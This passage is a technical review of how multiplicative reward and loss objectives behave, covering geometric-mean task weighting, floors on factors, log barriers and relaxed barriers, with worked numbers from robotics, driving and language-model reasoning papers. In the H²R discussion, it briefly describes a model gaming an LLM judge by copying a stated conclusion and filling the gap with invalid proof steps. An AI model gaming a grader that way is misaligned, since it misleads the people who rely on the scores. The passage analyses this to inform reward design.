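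Most of GLS's gain over equal weights is in segmentation, probably because the depth and segmentation losses are on different scales. The network outputs depth as a 16-bit integer, so an error of 100 on that scale gives a loss of 5,000, while guessing evenly among 20 categories gives a loss of about 3 per pixel. If the depth values went into the loss unscaled, depth made up almost all of the equally weighted sum. GLS removes that mismatch without tuning, but a suitable fixed weight might have removed much of it too. Its advantage over the adaptive methods is smaller and less consistent.

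The geometric mean can fall while one task gets worse, so Chennupati and colleagues overstate its benefit when they write that it ensures progress on every task. If two losses go from 0.01 and 1 to 0.001 and 5, their geometric mean falls from 0.1 to 0.07 while the second loss grows fivefold. Multiplying a task's loss by a constant doesn't protect that task, because the constant has no effect on the gradient's direction. Chennupati and colleagues instead multiply the objective by the geometric mean of the favoured losses. With one favoured task out of three, the exponent on its loss rises from 1/3 to 4/3, so its term in the gradient has four times the weight of each of the others.

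### Later comparisons

*Dual-Balancing for Multi-Task Learning* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested GLS on five benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage change in performance relative to training a separate model for each task.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Equal weights | GLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 | 3, on indoor scenes | −1.78 | +0.30 |
| Cityscapes | 2, on street scenes | −2.05 | −0.39 |
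| QM9 | 11 properties of molecules | −146.3 | −81.2 |
| Office-31 | 3 image classification tasks | −0.61 | −1.63 |
| Office-Home | 4 image classification tasks | −0.92 | −1.58 |

GLS did better than equal weights when the tasks had different kinds of loss or very different error sizes, and worse when every task was classification. On Office-31 it had the lowest average accuracy of all the methods tested. The losses are all of the same type, so there is little mismatch for GLS to correct, and because the dataset has only 4,110 images, the training losses may come close to zero.

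Lin and colleagues also report results for minimising the sum of the logarithms of the losses. This gives the same direction as GLS but without the multiplier G/n, which shrinks whenever any one loss is small. It scored +0.93 on Office-31, while on the other four benchmarks it differed from GLS by no more than the variation between runs. The shrinking multiplier therefore seems to have done more harm on Office-31 than the direction did.

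The direction does matter on QM9, but its effect differs between properties, which the average doesn't show. The table gives the average error on four of the eleven properties, where lower is better.

| Property | Separate models | Equal weights | GLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dipole moment | 0.062 | 0.096 | 0.332 |
| Energy of the highest occupied orbital | 58.8 | 67.5 | 143.1 |
| Zero-point vibrational energy | 4.52 | 12.4 | 4.45 |
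| Internal energy at absolute zero | 63.7 | 128.3 | 53.4 |

GLS beat even the separate models on five properties, but its error on the dipole moment was more than five times theirs. A product of losses would produce this pattern if some losses fell faster than others and so gained weight as they fell. IMTL-L, which learns weights close to 1/L, shows the same pattern, and this supports the explanation. Confirming it would require a record of the losses during training, not just the final errors.

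GLS has held up reasonably well against newer methods. *Rep-MTL* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2025) reprints the NYUv2 result for GLS alongside later work, and GLS ranks third of 24 multi-task methods. The top method, which is the paper's own, scores +1.70. *SIMS* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports new experiments that adapted a large pretrained image model and measured improvement over an older network.

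| Benchmark | Equal weights | GLS | SIMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 | +22.3% | +24.0% | +25.4% |
| Cityscapes | +19.6% | +30.0% | +30.8% |
| PASCAL-Context | +6.5% | +8.5% | +10.0% |

The large gain on Cityscapes came from depth, where GLS cut the relative error from 41.3 to 25.9, while segmentation became very slightly worse.

Chen and colleagues also built a two-task problem simple enough to plot. When they made either loss ten times as large as the other, training with equal weights reached quite different solutions, but GLS hardly changed. In both cases, some GLS runs got stuck at points where both losses could still have been lower. Chen and colleagues attribute this to local optima. A solved task can't have been the cause, because both losses stayed above zero. The twelve baselines in *MOON* (2026) include the equally weighted sum of log losses but not GLS.

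### Turning a loss into a satisfaction score

A designer can keep the multiplication and restore the usual meaning of zero by converting each loss into a score first. El Mabsout, Mysore and colleagues (2023), in *Anchored Learning for On-the-Fly Adaptation*, do this for drone controllers with the formula

f = w/(w + L)

Here w is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The score is 1 when the loss is zero, 0.5 when the loss equals w and 0.1 when the loss is 9w. It approaches zero as the loss grows but never reaches it. A low score therefore means failure again, and a solved task multiplies the other factors by 1.

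The conversion also changes the gradient of the geometric mean, where each loss now contributes a term proportional to ∇L/(w + L) instead of ∇L/L. For a squared error x², the old term is 2/x, which grows without limit as the task is solved, while the new one is 2x/(w + x²), which shrinks to zero. With losses of 0.0001 and 1 and w = 0.1 for both, the scores are 0.999 and 0.091. Halving the small loss raises the product of the scores by 0.05%, while halving the large one raises it by 83%.

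In exchange, the objective is no longer automatically independent of units, since w has to suit the scale of each loss. The ordinary kind of starvation also returns. A loss of 99w gives a score of 0.01, which cuts the product's slopes along the other scores to a hundredth of what they would be at a loss of zero. The bad score's own slope along its loss falls to a ten-thousandth. El Mabsout and colleagues choose each w so that unacceptable behaviour scores near zero, so they accept this weakness deliberately.

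Their controllers learn with a modified version of DDPG, which adjusts the policy to raise a critic's prediction of future rewards. The objective, which they call DDPG×, is the fourth root of a product of four factors. One is the critic's prediction, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The other three are converted from penalties, two for control that isn't smooth and one for extreme values just before the policy's final output.

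To test the multiplication, they trained six controllers on this product and six on a weighted sum of similar terms. The product-trained controllers varied much less and did as well or better on tracking error, motor acceleration and motor use, even though the sum's weights came from an extensive search. The test compares the whole multiplicative design with the whole additive one, so it doesn't show how much the conversion formula contributes.

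A second comparison used a task that rewarded only following the pilot's commands. After 300,000 training steps, DDPG× averaged 0.89, while ordinary DDPG and three other standard algorithms averaged between 0.36 and 0.40. The best single result from those four was 0.63, and controllers typically needed more than 0.8 to be responsive enough for real flight. Ordinary DDPG lacks both the multiplication and the smoothness penalties, so the gap can't be attributed to the product alone.

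El Mabsout and colleagues also multiply scores when they adapt a controller in flight. Their objective multiplies the predictions of two critics, one trained on real flight data and one trained in simulation, with an exponent that sets how much the simulation counts. A controller that forgets what it learned in simulation lowers the second factor and therefore the product. Without the simulation factor, controllers that had recently flown only gentle manoeuvres sometimes lost control when given a sharp command. With it, 15 adaptation steps made flight smoother and cut the average current from 13.7 to 7.2 amps. Tracking did not become more accurate. The average error rose from 12.6 to 14.1, a small change compared with the variation between measurements.

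## Floors that keep every factor above zero

A score such as w/(w + L) never reaches zero, but it can come so close that the other factors get almost no training signal. A floor prevents this by setting a positive lower limit on a factor. With a floor of 0.1, one failed factor can cut the signal for the others to about a tenth, but no further. The drawback is that a trial can fail a factor completely and still get a reward, sometimes a higher one than a trial that does moderately well on every factor.

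### Three ways to build a floor

Let f be a score between 0 and 1, and let a be a positive number below 1. Designers build floors in three ways:

- adding a constant: f + a
- rescaling: a + (1 − a)f
- clipping: max(f, a), which is the larger of f and a

Adding a constant a to a score f is nearly the same as rescaling it, because dividing f + a by 1 + a makes a perfect score 1 again and sets the floor at a/(1 + a). A factor's scale doesn't matter in a product, so the constant that Mysore and colleagues added to their robot scores acts as a rescaling floor. Clipping differs because it replaces every score below a with the same number.

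The table shows the effect on scores of 0, 0.8 and 0.9 when a is 0.1.

| Objective | Value | Slope along the failed score | Slope along 0.8 | Slope along 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product without a floor | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Rescaling | 0.075 | 0.67 | 0.082 | 0.074 |
| Clipping | 0.072 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

All three floors restore the gradient for the two good scores, but clipping removes it for the failed one. Raising that score from 0 to 0.05 leaves max(f, 0.1) at 0.1, so the objective does not reward the improvement.

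If the scores conflict, clipping can even make the failing one worse. Suppose two scores always add up to 1 and are now 0.1 and 0.9. The slope of the plain product with respect to the low score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so gradient ascent raises that score. Rescaling with a floor of 0.25 reduces the slope to 0.45, which is still positive. Clipping at 0.25 fixes the first factor at 0.25, so the objective becomes 0.25 times the second score, and gradient ascent pushes the first score down to zero.

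A floor does not create a gradient where a factor's score is flat. If a drone's tracking score is zero for all large errors, rescaling that score to stay above zero lets smoothness improve, but there is still no gradient for reducing those errors.

For pass/fail scores, clipping and rescaling are identical, since both turn 0 into the floor a and leave 1 unchanged. If a policy meets a criterion with probability p, the average factor is a + (1 − a)p. Its slope is 1 − a at every p, so clipping creates no flat region in the pass rate. Clipping does hide progress on graded scores, because trials that score 0.01 and 0.09 on a factor get the same credit when both scores are below a.

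Multiplying out two rescaled factors shows what a floor does to the objective:

(a + (1 − a)f₁)(a + (1 − a)f₂) = a² + a(1 − a)(f₁ + f₂) + (1 − a)²f₁f₂

The result combines a constant, a sum and a product. With a = 0.1, the coefficient is 0.09 for the sum and 0.81 for the product. With a = 0.25, the coefficients are 0.19 and 0.56. Raising the floor moves the objective from a product towards a sum, which restores the sum's training signal but also its tolerance of failure.

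### How much signal a floor restores

Rescaling or clipping can keep every factor at or above a floor a. When one factor is at the floor, the others receive a times the gradient they would receive if that factor were 1. If m factors are at the floor, the multiplier for the rest is aᵐ.

| Floor | One factor at the floor | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
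| 0.25 | 25% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

Even a small floor removes the saddle point where several scores are zero, as long as the floor doesn't clip the scores. If the designer adds 0.1 to each of four freely moving scores that start at zero, they reach 1 after about 50 units of time. With 0.01 instead, they take about 5,000 units, as if they had started at 0.01 without a floor.

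GRPO can use a lower floor because rescaling the rewards cancels any factor that is the same in every trial of a group. If one criterion always fails, a floor of 0.01 gives the other criteria about as much signal as a floor of 0.25.

Floors also eliminate all-zero groups. If five independent criteria each pass half the time and there is no floor, 78% of groups of eight trials contain only zeros. With the same floor a on every criterion, a trial that fails k of them earns aᵏ. The group then gives no signal only if all eight trials fail the same number of criteria, which happens in about one group in 5,500.

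### What a floor costs

If a designer clips two factors at a floor of 0.25, a trial that scores 0 and 1 earns 0.25, while a trial that scores 0.6 and 0.4 earns only 0.24. Rescaling with the same floor ranks these two trials correctly, because it turns 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.7 and 0.55, which multiply to 0.385. But it makes the same kind of mistake at lower scores. Two scores of 0.3 become 0.475 each and earn 0.226, which is less than the 0.25 that the trial with scores of 0 and 1 still earns.

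In general, a trial that fails one factor and is perfect on the rest earns exactly a. It beats any trial whose floored factors multiply to less than a. For a trial that scores s on each of n factors, that happens when

s < a^(1/n) with clipping

s < (a^(1/n) − a)/(1 − a) with rescaling

The table gives these thresholds, with clipping first and rescaling second.

| Floor | 2 factors | 5 factors | 10 factors |
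|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.63 / 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 / 0.24 | 0.63 / 0.59 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 / 0.33 | 0.76 / 0.68 | 0.87 / 0.83 |

With ten factors and a floor of 0.1, a trial that scores 0.75 on every factor ranks below one that fails one factor completely and is perfect on the other nine.

A perfect trial still earns 1, so the wrong ranking may do little harm if training can eventually bring every factor close to 1. It matters more when the factors conflict. If two scores always add up to 1, abandoning one factor to maximize the other earns the floor, a. An even compromise earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under clipping, so any floor above 0.25 makes abandoning one factor the better choice. Rescaling avoids this because the even compromise earns ((1 + a)/2)², which is larger than a whenever a is below 1.

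With pass/fail criteria and equal floors, a trial with fewer failures always gets a higher reward, but ranking policies by average reward can still put them in the wrong order. With five criteria and a floor of 0.25, a policy that always meets four criteria and never meets the fifth averages 0.25, although it never fully succeeds. A policy that meets all five in 20% of trials and none in the rest averages only about 0.20.

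### Choosing the floor

To choose a floor, a designer can first decide on the weakest all-round trial that should still outscore a trial with a failed factor. If that all-round trial scores s on each of n factors, the floor should be below sⁿ. This rule is exact for clipping and slightly stricter than necessary for rescaling. With s = 0.5, the floor must be below 0.25 for two factors, 0.031 for five and 0.001 for ten.

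With ten factors, if the floor is low enough to rank trials properly, a single failure leaves the other factors with less than a thousandth of their signal. Plain gradient ascent gains little from such a weak signal, although GRPO may gain more. Multiplying fewer scores or giving each factor its own floor is often better. A factor's floor can be high if failure is tolerable, and low or absent if failure should never be worthwhile. A separate bonus or penalty outside the product can also protect the ranking.

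For graded scores, rescaling is usually better than clipping because the failing factor keeps its gradient. Clipping makes more sense at the top of the range, where a zero gradient can be useful. For example, the robot in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* gets no further reward for moving its base closer once it is near the target, so it can then put the base wherever suits the arm.

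### Logic Tensor Networks

A very small floor can fix a gradient that is exactly zero while hardly changing the objective. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, train neural networks to satisfy logical statements, such as "if x is a friend of y, then y is a friend of x". Each statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and "x and y" has the value xy. If x and y are both 0, neither gets a gradient. The paper therefore rescales both values before multiplying them:

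x → (1 − ε)x + ε

Here ε is an arbitrarily small positive number. If it were 0.0001, each slope at the stuck point would be about 0.0001 instead of 0. Plain gradient descent would barely move with slopes that small, but Badreddine and colleagues train with Adam, which scales up small gradients.

Other logical operations need their inputs kept below 1. The value of "x or y" is x + y − xy, whose slopes in x and y are 1 − y and 1 − x, so both slopes are zero when x and y are 1. The statement is already fully true there, so the missing gradient matters only when a larger formula requires it to be false, as in "not (x or y)". Multiplying both values by 1 − ε restores the slopes. The same scaling keeps the gradient of the paper's "for all" formula from growing without limit as every value approaches 1.

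These changes slightly break some rules of logic. "x and true" should equal x, but it now equals (1 − ε)x + ε. Grouping also changes the result. "(True and true) and false" equals ε, while "true and (true and false)" equals almost 2ε. Badreddine and colleagues report that the stable operators were important in practice for numerical stability. However, all their examples use these operators, so no comparison shows how much the floor itself contributed.

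### SCOPE-RL's bounded penalties

*SCOPE-RL* uses much higher floors when it rewards a language model's reasoning. Once a program has confirmed that an answer is correct, a second language model sorts the reasoning steps into five categories: useful, mechanical, redundant, mistaken, or a needless retreat from a correct step. The reward multiplies the share of useful steps by a length factor and by one penalty factor for each of the other four categories:

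penalty factor = 1 − λr

Each category's score is 1 − r, where r is the share of steps in that category. Rescaling gives the score a floor of 1 − λ. The value of λ is 0.05 for mechanical steps, 0.20 for redundant ones, 0.25 for retreats and 0.40 for errors, so the floors are 0.95, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60.

With floors this high, multiplying the four penalty factors gives almost the same result as subtracting the four penalties from 1. If 20% of the steps are mechanical, 10% redundant, 5% retreats and 5% errors, multiplying gives 0.939 and subtracting gives 0.938.

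The floors mainly weaken the penalties. If half the steps are errors, the penalty factor is 0.8 with the floor and 0.5 without it. The stated purpose of the floors is to stop one bad category from reducing the reward to zero. But without them, a penalty factor of 1 − r would reach zero only if every step belonged to that category, and then the share of useful steps would be zero too.

The share of useful steps has no floor, and a wrong answer scores zero, so all-zero groups can still occur. In an ablation, removing all four penalties lowered average accuracy from 66.4% to 60.9%. This result supports having penalties, but none of the runs tested the floors alone by replacing 1 − λr with 1 − r.

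### Driving factors between 0.1 and 1

*Beyond Policy Support* (Selim, Cipriani and Johansson, 2026) uses a driving reward that combines floors with separate penalties. The policy learns from 3.2-second segments of recorded driving, each 32 steps long. At each step, the reward is progress along the route multiplied by six quality factors, minus any penalties. The factors cover staying on the drivable area, keeping to the centre of the lane, direction, speed, time to collision and comfort. Comfort never falls below 0.5 and the other five never fall below 0.1.

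If one of those five is at its floor, the reward for progress falls to a tenth of its normal value. If all six are at their floors, it falls to 0.000005 of that value, so the floors offer little help to a policy that drives badly in every respect. Progress has no floor, so the product is zero for a stationary car, and improving its lane position or comfort adds nothing until it moves.

The floor of 0.1 also allows some wrong rankings. A car that makes full progress but is badly off-centre earns 0.1 per step if it is otherwise perfect, which is more than the 0.05 earned by a car that makes 5% of full progress and is perfect in every other respect.

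Selim and colleagues keep the most serious failures out of this trade-off. A collision, or leaving the drivable area by more than 0.5 metres, replaces the reward for the whole segment with −5. After multiplying the factors, the reward subtracts penalties for smaller violations of the drivable area and very short times to collision. Inside the product, a low factor would shrink these penalties too. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* describes that problem in a reward that scales everything down when the robot violates a constraint. Penalties for other bad behaviour then shrink at the wrong time, so the designers turned them into positive scores.

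On difficult simulated routes, where other vehicles reacted to the car, Selim and colleagues' method scored 72.9, compared with 68.2 for imitation alone. They didn't vary the reward, so the result can't be used to judge their choice of floors.

### Answer gates with partial credit

In mathematical reasoning, an answer gate usually cancels all credit for intermediate work when the final answer is wrong. Liu and Xie (2026), in *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning*, keep a quarter of that credit. Their model, FSG-RL, solves a problem by writing several small Python functions, which a program then tests. The gate is

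g = η + (1 − η)Y, with η = 0.25

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gate multiplies up to 1.80 points of process credit, for code that runs, passes its tests and fits together. Outside the gate, the model can earn 0.25 for correct format and function signatures, 1.50 for a correct answer, and 0.75 if the program's output agrees with the answer it reports, even if both are wrong.

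The table compares the best possible wrong answer with the worst possible correct answer in a valid format.

| Part of the reward | Best wrong answer | Worst correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Format and signatures | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Process credit after the gate | 0.25 × 1.80 = 0.45 | 0 |
| Correct answer | 0 | 1.50 |
| Output agrees with reported answer | 0.75 | 0 |
| Total | 1.45 | 1.60 |

A correct answer in a valid format therefore always ranks above a wrong one. For other values of η, the best wrong answer earns 1 + 1.8η, so the ordering holds as long as η is below one third. At η = 0.4, the best wrong answer would earn 1.72, more than the lowest-scoring correct answer. The ordering also depends on the separate bonus of 1.50. Without it, a correct answer whose code failed every test could earn as little as 0.10.

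When every answer in a group is wrong, the floor lets GRPO favour the ones whose code passes more tests. But even then, agreement between output and answer is worth 0.75, more than the 0.45 available for all process credit. A consistent wrong answer with poor code can therefore outrank an inconsistent one with good code. Liu and Xie also point out that the ordering applies only to total rewards. Their method compares each function's code separately across the group, so code from a correct answer doesn't always get the larger advantage.

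Training with this reward raised accuracy on 400 test problems from 43.25% to 67.5%, but Liu and Xie report only one value of η, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the floor. The ablations in *What Broke & Why* compare the gated reward with an ungated sum and with a constant gate, but they don't isolate the effect of a floor either.

The closest thing to a direct test is in *H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026). A correct answer earns a reward of 0.6, plus up to 0.4 for the quality of its reasoning, as judged by another language model. Quality therefore has a floor, but correctness does not, so a wrong answer earns zero. The paper compares this hard gate with a soft gate, which gives wrong answers some credit for their reasoning, and with no gate.

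| Gate | Accuracy | Wrong answers with a reasoning score of 3 or more out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 45.65% | 0% |
| Soft | 41.30% | 18.7% |
| None | 39.13% | 34.2% |

The hard gate leads the soft one by only two of the 46 test problems, and three runs with the hard gate differed from each other by as much. The result is weak evidence against floors in general, but it suggests that a floor on correctness can reward invalid proofs. Most of the questions ask for a proof of a stated claim, so a model can copy the conclusion, fill the gap with invalid steps and still score well with the judge. By contrast, Liu and Xie's floor mostly rewards passing tests, which are harder to game.

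The comparison also used a setting where a hard gate should do relatively little harm. During training, the model received correct solutions to the two earlier parts of each problem, which made success more likely and all-zero groups less common.

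## Logarithms and the comparison with log barriers

A floor limits how much signal one bad factor can take from the others. Taking the logarithm of the product goes further, because each factor's slope then depends only on that factor, provided that all of them are above zero. With natural logarithms,

log P = log f₁ + log f₂ + … + log fₙ

∂(log P)/∂fᵢ = 1/fᵢ

The lowest factor in a product gets the largest gradient. In a product of losses, that factor is the loss of the task that is nearly solved. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the system that maximises a positive product also maximises its logarithm.

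At the scores of 0.01 and 0.8 from the two-factor example, the logarithm has this effect:

| Objective | Value | Slope along 0.01 | Slope along 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.008 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Logarithm of the product | −4.83 | 100 | 1.25 |

Taking the logarithm makes both slopes 125 times as large, because the gradient of log P is the gradient of P divided by P, which is 0.008 here. Their ratio is still 80 to 1, so gradient ascent on a single product moves in the same direction as before, as it does with the geometric mean. With a step size of 0.001, one step on the logarithm takes the scores to 0.11 and 0.801. The plain product would take the same step with a step size of 0.125. The advantage of the logarithm is that its multiplier, 1/P, falls automatically from 125 to 1 as the scores approach 1.

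Taking the logarithm removes the long plateau. If scores can move freely, each score f changes at the rate 1/f and reaches 1 after about half a unit of time, however many scores there are. Under the product, four scores that start at 0.01 need about 5,000 units to reach 1. This comparison slightly overstates the logarithm's advantage, since its slope of 100 at a score of 0.01 requires small steps. With a step size of 0.0001, the logarithm takes about 5,000 steps, against 500,000 for the product with a step size of 0.01.

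Taking logarithms changes the direction of training when the objective averages over many examples. Suppose the product is 0.008 on one example and 0.8 on another. An average of products gives the gradients of the two products equal weight, while an average of logarithms weights the first gradient 100 times as heavily as the second.

The logarithm also restores the slope of a low sigmoid score. A sigmoid with score f has slope f(1 − f). As Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger (2023) point out in *logLTN*, taking the logarithm divides this slope by f, leaving 1 − f, which is close to 1 for a very low score and never exceeds 1. For sigmoid scores of 0.01 and 0.8, the logarithm of the product has slopes of 0.99 and 0.2 along the two inputs, compared with 0.0079 and 0.0016 for the product itself. Machine-learning libraries compute the logarithm of a sigmoid in one operation, which avoids the overflow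 that can occur when software computes the score first and then takes its logarithm.

### Where the logarithm breaks down

For scores without a sigmoid, the slope 1/f grows without limit as f approaches zero. At a score of 0.000001 it is a million, and an ordinary step would move the parameters much too far. Many training programs prevent this by capping the length of the whole gradient. With a cap of 1, slopes of 100 and 1.25 shrink to about 1 and 0.0125, which leaves the good score with hardly more signal than the 0.01 it had under the product.

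The logarithm has no finite value at zero and no real value for negative numbers. If clipping has also made the score flat at zero, the software returns "not a number" for the gradient, as it does with the geometric mean. Adding a small constant inside the logarithm avoids the error, but the constant acts as a floor, with the same effects as any other floor.

A factor that is low and completely stuck does no harm under the logarithm as long as it stays above zero. A score clipped at 0.01 just adds a constant −4.6 to the objective, and the other scores keep their full slopes. The trouble comes from a factor that is nearly hopeless but still responds a little. Take the earlier example of a shared parameter that raises a score of 0.01 with a slope of 0.02 and lowers a score of 0.8 with a slope of 1. The logarithm's slope along that parameter is

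100 × 0.02 − 1.25 × 1 = 0.75

Training therefore still raises the parameter at the good score's expense.

One example that the model cannot fit can dominate a dataset in the same way. If the product is 0.5 on 99 examples and 0.0001 on one mislabelled example, the logarithm gives the mislabelled example a weight of 10,000, while the other 99 have a combined weight of 198. Sigmoid scores reduce this problem because their slopes stay below 1.

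### Log barriers

Engineers have long used the same formula to keep a search within limits. Suppose that a designer wants to maximise some objective g while keeping several margins c₁ to cₙ above zero, such as the gap between a motor's temperature and its maximum. A log barrier adds the logarithms of the margins to the objective:

g + μ(log c₁ + log c₂ + … + log cₙ)

The logarithm of a margin falls to minus infinity as the margin shrinks to zero, so the maximiser stays inside the constraints. The positive weight μ controls how far inside. For example, to maximise x while keeping it below 1, the barrier method maximises x + μ log(1 − x), whose maximum is at x = 1 − μ, which is 0.9 for μ = 0.1 and 0.99 for μ = 0.01. The maximisers for all values of μ form the central path, which converges to the true solution as μ approaches zero.

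Barrier methods usually follow this path by lowering μ in stages and starting each stage from the previous answer. Starting with a tiny μ is harder because the slope then changes abruptly near the limit. In the example, gradient ascent is stable near the answer only if its step size is below about 2μ.

*IPO* (2019) brought this method to reinforcement learning with limits on average costs. It adds a log barrier for each limit, weighted by 1/t, to the objective of PPO, a common policy gradient method. *CSPO* (2026) notes that a larger t approximates a hard limit more closely but makes gradients steeper near it. *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization* (2018) used a barrier to limit how far each update moves the policy, because PPO's ordinary penalty does not guarantee that the policy stays within that limit.

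*A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) shows the connection with products most clearly. The gradient of its log-barrier objective is the main objective's gradient plus, for each constraint, the constraint's gradient divided by its value, which is the 1/fᵢ rule again. Without the main objective and with μ set to 1, the barrier is the logarithm of the product of the margins.

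A barrier method, however, needs a strictly feasible start, where every margin is positive, and the barrier then keeps the search inside the feasible region. With a starved product, the search starts on the boundary, where one or more factors are zero and the barrier is undefined. If the scores can be negative, it may start outside the region. Engineers with an infeasible start usually solve a separate problem first, such as raising the smallest margin above zero.

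Small values also mean different things in log barriers and products of scores. With a log barrier, the best design often lies right beside a limit, so a tiny positive margin can be acceptable, and lowering μ lets the search approach that limit. In a product of scores, a tiny factor is a failure, and lowering the weight on its logarithm relative to some other objective would reduce the penalty for that failure.

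Even from a feasible start, too long a step can cross the boundary. *Safe non-smooth black-box optimization with application to policy search* (2019) points out that the barrier's gradient grows to infinity near the boundary, so no single bound on how fast the gradient changes holds everywhere. Its method instead uses local bounds, and it applies the logarithm only to the tightest constraint, whereas a log-product applies it to every factor.

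### Relaxed barriers

A relaxed log barrier has a value on both sides of the boundary. It follows the logarithm down to a small switching point δ and then continues as a simpler curve. Kim, Lee and Park (2024), in *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards*, use a quadratic below δ:

B(z) = log δ − ½[((z − 2δ)/δ)² − 1]

Here z is the margin or score. The quadratic matches the logarithm's value, slope and curvature at δ. *L3Ms* (2024), which imposes constraints on language models, continues with a straight line instead, so the slope never exceeds its value at the switching point. The table compares the slopes when δ is 0.1.

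| Score | Logarithm | Quadratic below 0.1 | Straight line below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 19 | 10 |
| 0 | none | 20 | 10 |
| −1 | none | 120 | 10 |

If two scores are zero, both now get a positive slope, so the saddle point disappears. Each negative score adds its own penalty, so two failures can no longer multiply into an apparent success. The designer has to leave the scores unclipped, because clipping them at zero would remove the gradient that raises them.

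In exchange, a relaxed barrier gives complete failure only a finite penalty. With the quadratic and δ = 0.1, a score of zero receives the same penalty as a score of 0.022 under the true logarithm. The barrier therefore allows some of the same compensation as a floor. Lowering δ increases the penalty for failure but makes the slopes steeper.

Relaxed barriers came to machine learning from control engineering. *Relaxed Logarithmic Barrier Function Based Model Predictive Control of Linear Systems* (2015) uses them in controllers that repeatedly plan a short way ahead. They suit noisy training methods because the calculation can continue when an update lands outside the limits. *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Constrained Optimization based on Adaptive Relaxed Barrier Functions* (2025) lists this as their advantage over ordinary barriers, which need some way to bring such updates back inside.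 *Beyond Pure Sampling* (2026) recommends them for reinforcement learning for the same reason, since a policy has to explore and may break constraints as it does. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies one to a second critic that tracks safety.

Kim and colleagues put the relaxed barrier directly into the reward for a four-legged robot. They set a desired range for quantities such as body height, joint angles and the timing of each foot's contact with the ground. At each time step, the reward adds the relaxed logarithms of the distances to both ends of every range. For example, the robot's speed should be within 0.4 metres per second of the command, and δ is 0.2. If the robot moves 1 metre per second faster than the command, the distance to the upper limit is −0.6. The relaxed logarithm has a slope of 25 there, before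 multiplying by a weight of 0.1, so a small improvement earns more reward even far outside the range.

Such large penalties can make it worthwhile for a policy to end a trial early. Kim and colleagues therefore trained one critic on the barrier reward and another on the ordinary reward, which includes a penalty for ending early. They rescaled the two sets of advantages before adding them so that the barrier's sharp penalties could not dominate the sum.

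The resulting policies worked on real robots, including a 45-kilogram one that galloped at 4.67 metres per second and got over obstacles up to 58 centimetres high. In simulation, halving or doubling δ did not noticeably change how well the robot followed speed commands, but extreme values distorted its movements, for instance by making it lift its feet too high. These tests support relaxed barriers as a practical reward, but they varied only δ, so they don't show how well a product of the same scores would have worked.

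### The mean of logs and the log of the mean

A designer can take the logarithm of each sampled trial's reward and then average the results, as Kim and colleagues in effect do, or average the rewards first and then take the logarithm. The two methods can rank policies differently. If policy A earns 0.4 in every trial, while policy B earns 0.9 in half of its trials and 0.1 in the other half, the first method ranks A higher and the second ranks B higher.

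| Objective | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.4 | 0.5 | B |
| Log of the mean reward | −0.92 | −0.69 | B |
| Mean of the log rewards | −0.92 | −1.20 | A |

The mean of the logs favours consistency, because one very bad trial lowers it more than one very good trial raises it. That may suit a designer who cares about reliability, but it is a different goal from a high average reward.

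The mean of the logs does cure starvation when every factor is positive. The logarithm of a product reward is a sum, so its mean is the sum of the factors' mean logarithms, and a low average on one factor no longer scales down the gradient for the others. With pass/fail criteria, however, the cure gives up the reason for multiplying. A failed criterion needs a floor a before its logarithm exists. If the policy meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, the average is

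mean of log R = log a × [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

The bracket is the average number of failures per trial, so this objective is just a sum of pass rates. Like a high floor, it can favour a policy that never fully succeeds. A policy that always misses one of five criteria averages one failure per trial. It scores better than a policy that meets all five in half of its trials and none in the rest, which averages 2.5 failures.

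The log of the mean keeps the original goal for any single task. If the success rate on a task is p, the gradient of log p is ∇p/p, the ordinary gradient divided by the success rate. With five independent criteria that each pass half the time, p is 1/32, so taking the log raises the slope with respect to each criterion's pass rate from 0.0625 to 2. If one criterion passes only 1% of the time instead, the slopes for the other four rise from 0.00125 to 2.

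Estimating that gradient from a few trials is harder. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the gradient of log p is the average of ∇log π over successful trials only. Its method, MaxRL, therefore averages over the successes in a group and leaves the parameters alone if there are none. In practice it also subtracts the group's mean reward, which gives each trial the advantage

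A = (R − group mean) / group mean

GRPO divides by the standard deviation instead. The table gives the advantages in a group of eight.

| Successes | GRPO: success | GRPO: failure | MaxRL: success | MaxRL: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 7 | −1 |
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

MaxRL gives much more weight to a rare success, but neither method gets anything from an all-zero group. Small groups also limit the rescaling. With N trials, averaging over the successes multiplies the ordinary gradient by

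(1 − (1 − p)^N) / p

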